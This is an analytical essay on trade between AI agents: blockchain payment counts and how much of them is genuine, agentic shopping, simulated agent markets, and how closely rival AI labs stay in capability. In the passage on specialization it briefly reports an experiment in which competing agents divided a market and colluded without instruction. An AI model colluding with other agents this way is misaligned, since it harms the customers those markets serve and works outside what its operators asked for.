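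Most of the trades that Google DeepMind researchers imagine in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) fail this test. The paper describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where AI agents do business with each other. In one example, a robot pays another robot to do a job because the second robot is closer. The second robot may pay an online agent for information about where other robots are, to check that the price is fair. In other examples, research agents pay for access to another organization's simulators or data, and one personal assistant pays another to give up a hotel room they both want. The sellers have a location, information, equipment or a claim on a room, and none of them needs to be better at thinking than the buyer.

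Evans and colleagues also expect billions of agents to interact, but they emphasize roles more than differences in ability. A court works because someone fills the role of judge, whoever that person is. They think institutions for AI agents could work the same way, in which case copies of one model could fill all the roles.

### One transaction, step by step

Suppose an agent is repairing a company's program and wants an outside service to check the code for security flaws. Several new standards cover parts of this purchase.

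1. **Finding a seller.** The agent searches a catalog of services. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents publish descriptions of what they can do.
2. **Describing the task.** The agent sends the code and a request. It can use A2A if the seller is another agent, or Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data, if the seller is a program.
3. **Agreeing on a price.** With x402, a payment standard from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, the seller's server replies with "402 Payment Required", a web code that was hardly ever used before, and a price of, say, 5 cents. The agent can accept the price or go elsewhere.
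4. **Paying.** The agent signs a permission to transfer 5 cents in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, records the transfer on a blockchain (a public ledger) and pays the network fee. Google's AP2 can provide evidence that the agent's user authorized the purchase.
5. **Checking the result.** The agent reads the security report and decides whether to trust it.

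The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, covers the third and fourth steps for ordinary shopping by letting a person complete a purchase inside a chat.

None of these standards guarantees that the work is good, which is a bigger problem for skills than for data. An agent that buys a share price can compare it with another source, but one that buys a security check because it can't find the flaws itself may be unable to tell a thorough report from a careless one. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) says the market still needs, among other things, reputations that an agent can check on its own.

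Catalogs are also less useful than their size suggests. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined Coinbase's catalog of x402 services in June 2026. Its 25,163 listings for Base, the blockchain that Coinbase started, directed payments to only 811 different recipients. Of these, 624 had received at least one x402 payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Two sellers that generated listings from templates accounted for more than three quarters of the catalog.

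### How much of the trade is real

Most purchases of AI services leave no public record, but x402 payments appear on blockchains, where anyone can count them. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports a count by the analytics company Chainalysis. The Base blockchain had carried about 1,500 x402 payments by mid-2025, and the running total passed 138 million in the third quarter of 2026. Over 87 percent of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

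Ling and colleagues studied 137 million payments, worth $44 million in total, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went. If one source had funded a group of wallets that all paid the same recipient, and the recipient sent the money back to that source, the payments probably did not represent outside demand.

| Type of payment on Base | Share of payments | Share of value |
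|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: between wallets in one linked group that is not fully closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Neither of these | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In one linked group, a funder put in $10,000 and supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. The wallets then made more than 31 million payments to a single recipient, which returned 98 percent of the $416,000 it received to the funder. The researchers don't accuse such groups of fraud, since some could be a company's internal accounts for real customers, but the payments can't count as independent trade.

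At most $20.3 million of the $44 million could be genuine, and only $188,000 demonstrably went from outside buyers to services in the catalog. The true figure could be anywhere in between, because some sellers don't advertise in the catalog. The number of payments is an even worse guide to genuine trade than their value. Facilitators pay the network fees, so a buyer can pay itself millions of times at almost no cost. Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce the whole count for about $356,000 in fees, or a quarter of a cent per payment.

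Even a genuine payment may not come from an AI agent, because an ordinary script that buys the same data every hour leaves the same record. Hodge, who writes for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, started with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million, and then looked for payers that behaved like agents, for example by paying varied amounts that averaged less than a dollar. Likely agents accounted for 7.5 percent of the remaining value (about $1.9 million) under a loose test and 0.6 percent (about $150,000) under a strict one. In 2026 the likely agents spent roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Hodge acknowledges that the method may miss agents that buy the same service repeatedly at a fixed price.

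Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment on five blockchains that had the same technical form as an x402 payment, whether or not it used x402. In August 2026, 88 percent of that money went through one service for moving funds between blockchains. Bitquery classed most of the payments, by number, as tiny purchases by software, but two repetitive loops made up 83 percent of those, leaving about 2.2 million payments a month. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, from an investor in the industry, reduces a reported $24 million in 30 days to $1.6 million by removing payments that were not on a blockchain and payments that went in circles. Its total still includes payments by ordinary scripts, which may explain why it is so much higher than Hodge's.

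It is also unclear whether the trade is growing. *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reports that x402 volume fell 93 percent during 2026. Chainalysis's rising total doesn't contradict this, because it is cumulative. Chainalysis also found that new wallets now make their first payment a median of 18 minutes after receiving money, compared with 73 days in late 2025, and that their owners refill them more often. Developers may be using these wallets for real work, but an operator moving money between its own wallets would produce the same pattern.

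Base does seem to have a small core of regular sellers. Fewer than 6 percent of July's sellers received anything in August, and the median seller in August earned $2.50. But Bitquery found that about three quarters of the roughly 1,300 sellers with at least ten payments in July were still in business.

### Is a patchwork forming?

Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for stable, closely connected groups of agents as an early sign of a patchwork AGI. Ling and colleagues' map of payments on Base shows few such groups. Nearly all the money goes from buyers to a seller and no further, and sellers rarely share customers. The most densely connected group contains 94 wallets, none of them belonging to the busiest sellers. There are almost no chains in which one agent hires a second, which hires a third.

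A healthy market for data could look similar, since a weather service has many customers and doesn't need to buy anything from them. Agents may also hire each other in ways that blockchains don't record, such as through ordinary company accounts. But the network is thin even though x402 has made tiny payments much easier, so payment costs were probably not the main obstacle. A lack of trust, difficulty finding sellers, or a lack of things worth buying could explain it.

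### What agents buy

Grigera Naón reports that agents pay for computing power, live web data, code tools and help from more capable models. Live Bitcoin News (2026) gives a similar list from Base, including web searches, market data and sessions in a remote browser. a16z crypto adds image generation and a sales-lead service that sales teams' agents call and pay automatically.

| Purchase | What the buyer lacks | Is it a specialized skill? |
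|---|---|---|
| Web searches, market prices, sales leads | Data | No |
| Browser sessions, computing power | Tools or computing time | No |
| Security check of computer code | A tool, or possibly a skill | Only if the seller's model is better at finding flaws |
| Image generation | A skill, if the buyer's model only writes text | Yes |
| An answer from a more capable model | A skill | Not if the seller is better at everything |

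Image generation passes the test most clearly, although some general-purpose models now make images themselves. The security check is ambiguous because the buyer sees only the report, which could come from a conventional program, a model tuned to find flaws, or the same general-purpose model the buyer runs, given a better prompt.

Paying a more capable model for help is a trade in intelligence. But like routing requests by difficulty, it favors a few general models of different sizes over a separate model for each profession.

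None of these counts separates agents' spending on skills from their spending on data and tools. Hodge comes closest by grouping the sellers on Base by function. In late 2025, much of the spending was speculation on novelty tokens, along with a burst of payments to one AI-analysis service. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went to a single payment contract. Spending on AI services picked up again in mid-2026 through an intermediary that routes agents' payments, but "AI services" could mean anything from renting a general-purpose model to hiring a specialist.

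The x402 market does resemble the agoric computing that Miller and Drexler described in 1988, which didn't need programs to differ in intelligence either.

### People shopping through agents

Much of what companies call "agentic commerce" is people using an AI assistant to buy ordinary goods. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, starting with Etsy sellers, and said it would soon add more than a million Shopify merchants (Fortune, 2025). Users could confirm their shipping details and pay without leaving ChatGPT, while the shops handled delivery and returns (Modern Retail, *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, 2026).

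The service lasted less than six months. Albu's *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (2026) reports that Walmart offered about 200,000 products through it, but that shoppers were roughly three times less likely to complete a purchase there than when they clicked through to Walmart's own site. Only about a dozen Shopify merchants were using such tools, according to Shopify's president, as reported by TechRound. OpenAI removed the feature on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026). TechInformed reports that OpenAI said the first version was not flexible enough, and that the company extended ACP to help people find and compare products instead.

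Shopping through AI has grown since then. In *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part*, Jarboe (2026) reports that AI shopping orders on Shopify rose 15-fold, but that tests found shops' checkouts, product data and refunds were not ready for agents. In November OpenAI tried payments again with ChatGPT Wallet. Subscribers in the United States can link a credit card, let an agent shop, and approve the purchase themselves with a biometric check (*OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet*, International Business Times, 2026).

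A person who buys shoes this way isn't taking part in trade between AI systems, however large the sales become. Walmart's replacement for Instant Checkout comes closer, because it puts Walmart's own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, so two companies' AI systems now work together on one purchase. But Walmart's customers use Sparky because it has access to their Walmart account and shopping cart. ChatGPT could presumably do the same job if Walmart gave it that access, so Sparky contributes permissions and data.

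### Experimental markets

Researchers have also simulated markets to see how agents behave in them. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) had 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and home-repair firms, each represented by an agent. Customers' agents searched for businesses, asked questions, compared offers and paid. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search tool returned the right businesses, but results became much worse as the number of options grew. All the models also tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times more than making a better offer.

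This would be a serious problem for a market in specialized skills. A specialist that takes a minute to prepare an excellent offer would lose to a mediocre agent that replies in a second, and would have little reason to improve. Newer models may choose more carefully, and a marketplace could avoid the problem by collecting all offers before showing any.

Anthropic has run trials with real money. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop for human customers in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock and set the prices, and lost money at first. In Project Deal, which Anthropic described in 2026, Claude models bought and sold employees' belongings on their behalf. The 69 employees each had a $100 budget, and the agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. Employees with a more capable model got better deals, and those with a weaker one didn't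 notice they were doing worse.

The trades in Project Deal happened because one person had an object that another wanted, and they would have made sense with the same model on both sides. The difference in ability between the models affected who gained most. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites earlier research with a similar result and warns that negotiating agents could widen inequality between their users.

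Even if sellers in a market settled into separate specialties, they might not have different skills. A seller may offer only one product because it is best at that product, or because staying out of a rival's business keeps prices high. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which competing agents divided a market among themselves and colluded without being told to.

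### Two million agents, few replies

Evans and colleagues describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of a society of interacting minds. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the network's more than two million agents could do better together than one of them alone. The researchers had their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, post problems there.

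The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be difficult for the best AI models. For comparison, the researchers gave the same questions to two models that many of Moltbook's agents run on.

| Questions | GPT-5.2 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | At least one correct comment on Moltbook | Discussion as a whole reached the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,158 | 7.0% | 15.7% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
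| The 35 that received comments | 14.3% | 20.0% | 11.4% | 8.6% |

Moltbook's score on the full set is low mainly because 98.4 percent of the posts got no comments. The second row is a fairer comparison of ability, but it covers only 35 questions, and the differences come from just one to four of them, which is too few to establish much. More than three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant. The researchers also removed the comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models as hints. The hints helped three models and hurt five.

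Li and colleagues then posted school mathematics problems with the necessary facts scattered across several comments, so an agent had to combine what others had written. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no reply from Moltbook's agents. The replies to the other ten included 12 attempted solutions, 11 of them correct. In the simplest task, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. Of 50 such posts, 35 got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the rest continued the count correctly.

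The agents seldom tried to combine information, though they usually could when they tried. They had no obvious reason to, because nobody paid them and their owners had not asked them to help strangers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a large population of agents doesn't organize itself into something more capable, but weak evidence about what paid agents would do. It also doesn't test specialists, since many of Moltbook's agents run on the same few general-purpose models and have little to teach each other.

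Lee and colleagues argue that no real society of AI agents exists yet. They say its members would need their own objectives, shared rules, the freedom to make decisions, and lasting interaction in large numbers. AI agents that plan, write and review one company's software do not qualify, because they serve a single goal despite having different roles.

### Buying more of the same

A much larger market could develop without specialized skills. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They think the kinds of mental work that today's AI can do will probably become a commodity, with standard quality and interchangeable suppliers.

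Standards such as MCP and x402 help buyers switch sellers without signing a new contract or rewriting much software. An agent with an urgent job might hire a thousand copies of its own model from other companies for an hour, only because those companies have idle chips. Real payments would pass between different owners, but they would be for computing time rather than specialized services, since the copies have the same skills as the agent hiring them.

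## Can there be many AI powers without specialization?

Several companies could keep each other in check even if each had a model that did everything. The situation in late 2026 is closer to this than to a world where AI systems trade specialized services. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sell a general-purpose model that can attempt almost any work done in words. The models differ in weights, base model and owner because the companies compete, not because they divide labor.

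### How close the rivals are

Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so we can convert a gap in points into a rough gap in time. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied that score about a week later, as Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

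Google and the developers of open-weight models were further behind. The table draws on Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, for October; Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) for September; and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) for December. Raschka used a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score.

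| Model and date | Measure | Points behind the leader | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon, October | ECI | 3 | Under 3 months |
| The same model, after Fable 5.2 | ECI | 8 | About 7 months |
| Best open-weight model, September | ECI | 5 | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, open-weight), December | Artificial Analysis | 31 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (US, open-weight), December | Artificial Analysis | 45 | 177 days |
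| GLM-5.3 (China, open-weight), October | ECI for cybersecurity | 11 | 6–7 months |

These gaps change with every release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap has grown by a day every day since. Argon is no longer Google's best model. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Argon's successor, Carbon, first on another Artificial Analysis index on October 28, less than two weeks before Fable 5.2 came out.

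Gaps between models are larger on harder tests. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4 percent for Fable 5.2 and 10.9 percent for Google's Carbon. Google is therefore level with the leaders on some tests and well behind them on others.

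### One common factor and a smaller one

A single index is a fair summary only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI checked this with 17 benchmarks. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means both rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, a surprisingly small drop.

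Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* goes further with a method called principal component analysis. It looks for the weighted sum of scores

c = Σ wⱼ zⱼ

that varies most from model to model, where zⱼ is a model's score on benchmark j and the squares of the weights wⱼ add up to 1. It then looks for another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation.

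The first sum captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model scores high on it by doing well on the tests generally. The second sum, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weights to tests in which a model works as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining sums looked like noise.

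The common factor is weaker evidence about today's rivals than it looks, because the data mix old models with new ones. Suppose two companies each release a model in 2024 and another in 2026. One company's models score 52 and then 92 in coding, and 48 and then 88 in mathematics. The other company's models have the same scores with the subjects swapped. Across all four models, general ability accounts for 99 percent of the variation. But the two 2026 models have equal general ability and differ only in that one is better at coding and the other at mathematics. Epoch AI also estimated missing scores from those of the most similar models, which may have made the common factor look a little stronger.

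Epoch AI describes two worlds in which models could improve at all tasks together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer that raises it improves its models at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers pay for work on all of them because customers want them all. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

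In a deep world, rivals can differ only in overall ability. In a contingent world, they could specialize in different fields, but only if none could afford to cover them all. So far, the leading companies have been able to afford to cover every field.

### Seventeen points between tied models

The 2025 pattern has partly lasted. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the math version of the ECI but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Kan and colleagues found that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also weak at software engineering, although it came first overall on their test.

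A larger difference appeared when Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, drafting short research articles and planning experiments. In the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent. In November, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65 percent, while Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

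So two models that tie on an index of benchmarks can differ widely in how well they do office work, and one company's upgrade can greatly improve this work while another's doesn't improve it at all. The size of the gap is less certain. The October round had 11 tasks with one attempt at each, so completely failing one can lower a model's score by nine points. The tasks also come from a single employer. A law firm or a chip designer might rank the two models in the opposite order, as GDPx does.

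### Comparative advantage or preference

The two tests allow only a crude estimate of opportunity costs, because benchmark scores don't directly measure how much useful work a model does per dollar. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Epoch AI's tasks was 79 percent of Fable 5.2's, and Fable's score on GDPx was 85 percent of Astra's. If scores were proportional to useful work per dollar, each model would have a comparative advantage in one kind of work, and a customer who needed both kinds would do best to buy from both companies.

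That would be a real gain, though a small one. Suppose each of two models does 100 jobs per dollar in its better field, and some fraction r of that in the other. A customer with two dollars wants equal numbers of both jobs. Buying from both suppliers gets 100 of each. If one supplier disappears, the customer spends both dollars on the other and gets

200r / (1 + r)

of each.

| Ability in the weaker field (r) | Jobs of each kind from one supplier | Loss |
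|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | None |
| 95% | 97 | 3% |
| 80% | 89 | 11% |
| 50% | 67 | 33% |
| 5% | 10 | 90% |

With the two scores above, this customer would lose between 8 and 12 percent of its output if it lost either Anthropic or OpenAI, but nearly all of its output if it lost one of two true specialists, as in the last row.

The advantages also change hands too quickly to support a lasting division of labor. Artificial Analysis notes that Google has historically underperformed in coding, yet Google's Carbon ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on its index of coding agents. Some apparent advantages come from rules about what models may answer rather than from skill. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had the best biology score on GDPx, but Kan and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refusing more of the questions.

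For everyday work, the choice of model is mostly a matter of taste. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks that Fable 5.2 will not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that users may prefer one or the other for its style. He recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan and colleagues similarly think that people on social media are enthusiastic about Neon because it is pleasant to work with, and that its fans don't give it problems hard enough to show its limits.

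Companies price their models as substitutes, whereas sellers of unrelated services have no reason to match each other's price cuts. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google priced Carbon below both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, although this was an introductory offer. Anthropic had already made Fable 5.2 considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1.

### Why rivals stay close

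The leading developers mostly use the same network design, train on much of the same public text, and buy chips from a few designers and manufacturers. Staff also move between these companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. Both companies are based in California, which doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. Engineers who change jobs can't legally take the code, but they will remember which experiments failed.

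A developer with far less hardware than its rivals can stay within a few months of the frontier. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Yet in December the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one, which came from Amazon, the owner of some of the world's largest data centers. This comparison doesn't put China ahead overall, because American companies keep their best models closed.

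Distillation may be part of the reason, since a company that is behind can train its model on the answers of a stronger one that someone else paid to develop. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

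People disagree about how much of the catching up distillation explains. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, and nobody has published the experiment that would settle the question by training the same model with and without the American answers. Two other facts count against distillation as the whole explanation. It can't explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are so close to each other if they don't distill one another's models. Amazon could presumably have used the same technique as Moonshot, unless the terms of service held it back, but it still ended up further behind.

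If distillation matters a lot, benchmarks may overstate the followers' abilities. A student model can learn to answer the kinds of question it has seen answered without becoming equally good at unfamiliar work. Two findings hint at this. Open-weight models did badly even on the well-defined tasks in Epoch AI's October round, according to Mantell and Stewart, and the lag in cybersecurity is about twice the one Raschka found on a general index. But weaker models of any origin tend to do worse on harder tests, so these findings don't prove that distillation is the cause.

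### Specialists need each other, equals do not

Specialization and parity can both produce a multipolar outcome, but they restrain the powerful in different ways. A company with only a legal model has to buy medicine and engineering from someone else. If it attacks its suppliers or drives them out of business, it loses what they supplied, as in the last row of the table. If Anthropic or OpenAI ruined the other, it would lose access to little that its own model couldn't provide, and it would gain its rival's customers.

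Those customers benefit from being able to replace a supplier, because no single company can dictate terms to them. In the short run, though, switching is harder than the table implies. OpenAI's customers couldn't all move to Anthropic tomorrow, because Anthropic doesn't have enough idle chips to serve them, and computing capacity takes nine months to double even at the current pace.

In a world of equals, rivals restrain an ambitious company because they can do whatever it can. They can find the flaws in its software, match its products and advise the governments that regulate it. This works only while the companies remain roughly equal. Trading partners, by contrast, can depend on each other even when they are unequal. In Ricardo's example, Portugal was better than England at making both wine and cloth and still gained from trade. But a company has no use for its rivals if its model is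 better than theirs at everything and it can run as many copies as it likes.

Mutual dependence would not be very secure either. A company that relied on a rival's medical model could train its own or distill the rival's, and it would have the strongest reason to do so when relations were worsening. The most lasting dependence in the industry today is on chip makers, which AI models don't yet replace.

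### What a three-month lead is worth

Whether a company a few months ahead is still an equal depends on how fast the technology moves. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. If two developers improve at the same rate and one is L months ahead, its model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

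2^(L / D)

where D is the doubling time in months. With L at 3 and D at 3.6, the factor is about 1.8. Public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so a developer three months behind would be at about 15 hours.

| Doubling time | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 3.6 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.8 months | 1.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
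| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |

Mozilla made a similar calculation from earlier METR data and got a factor of 1.74, using a lag of 4.4 months between closed and open models and a doubling time of 5.5 months for the closed ones. At METR's newer, faster rate, the same lag gives a factor of 2.3, so the open models are further behind in capability even though the lag in months hasn't changed.

A factor of 1.8 is probably not decisive, because a team that can't give its model a 27-hour job can often split the job in two and have a person check the work in between. A factor of 64 would matter much more, because a model limited to 25 minutes of work can't easily replace one that works unaided for 27 hours. The calculation covers only the length of tasks and leaves out how many copies each side can run, which could outweigh a moderate difference in ability.

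### Will parity last?

The past three years suggest that it will. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months. Companies have also recovered after falling behind. SemiAnalysis predicted the demise of Google's Gemini models earlier in 2026. In November, Kan and colleagues wrote that this prediction had clearly been wrong, though they still placed Google well behind the top two.

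This pattern makes sense because selling a model shows competitors what is possible and lets them study its answers, and copying an idea that works costs less than finding it among many that don't. Customers who pay for cheaper open models also keep the suppliers of those models in business. By August 2026, open models could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues observed in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026).

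The main argument that parity will break is that AI now does a growing share of AI research, so a better model could help its owner build the next one faster. Suppose two companies start level, but one company's task length doubles every 3 months and the other's every 3.6. After a year the leader is 2.4 months ahead. After two years it is 4.8 months ahead, and its task length is 2.5 times its rival's. That is slow enough for the rival to respond. If the leader's growing advantage kept shortening its doubling time, the gap would grow much faster. Fable 5.2's score was above the earlier trend, which fits with faster research, but Bogaart and colleagues warn that it is a single data point.

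Differences in revenue could also break parity. If Epoch AI's contingent world is the real one, every improvement in every field costs money, and only companies with enormous revenue can keep improving at everything. Companies that run short might give up some fields and specialize, while the leader continues to do everything. A breakdown of parity could therefore bring back a modest division of labor.

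A company could also stop selling its best model. Rivals then couldn't distill it, and outsiders couldn't see how large its lead was. All the gaps in this section are between models the public can use, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) repeats an estimate from a post on X that Anthropic's internal models are about 1.7 months ahead of its public ones. The post is thin evidence for the number, but at the current pace, a lead of that size would let the internal models complete tasks 1.4 times as long. If the doubling time fell to a month, they could complete tasks more than three times as long, and rivals might learn of the lead only when the company chose to use it.
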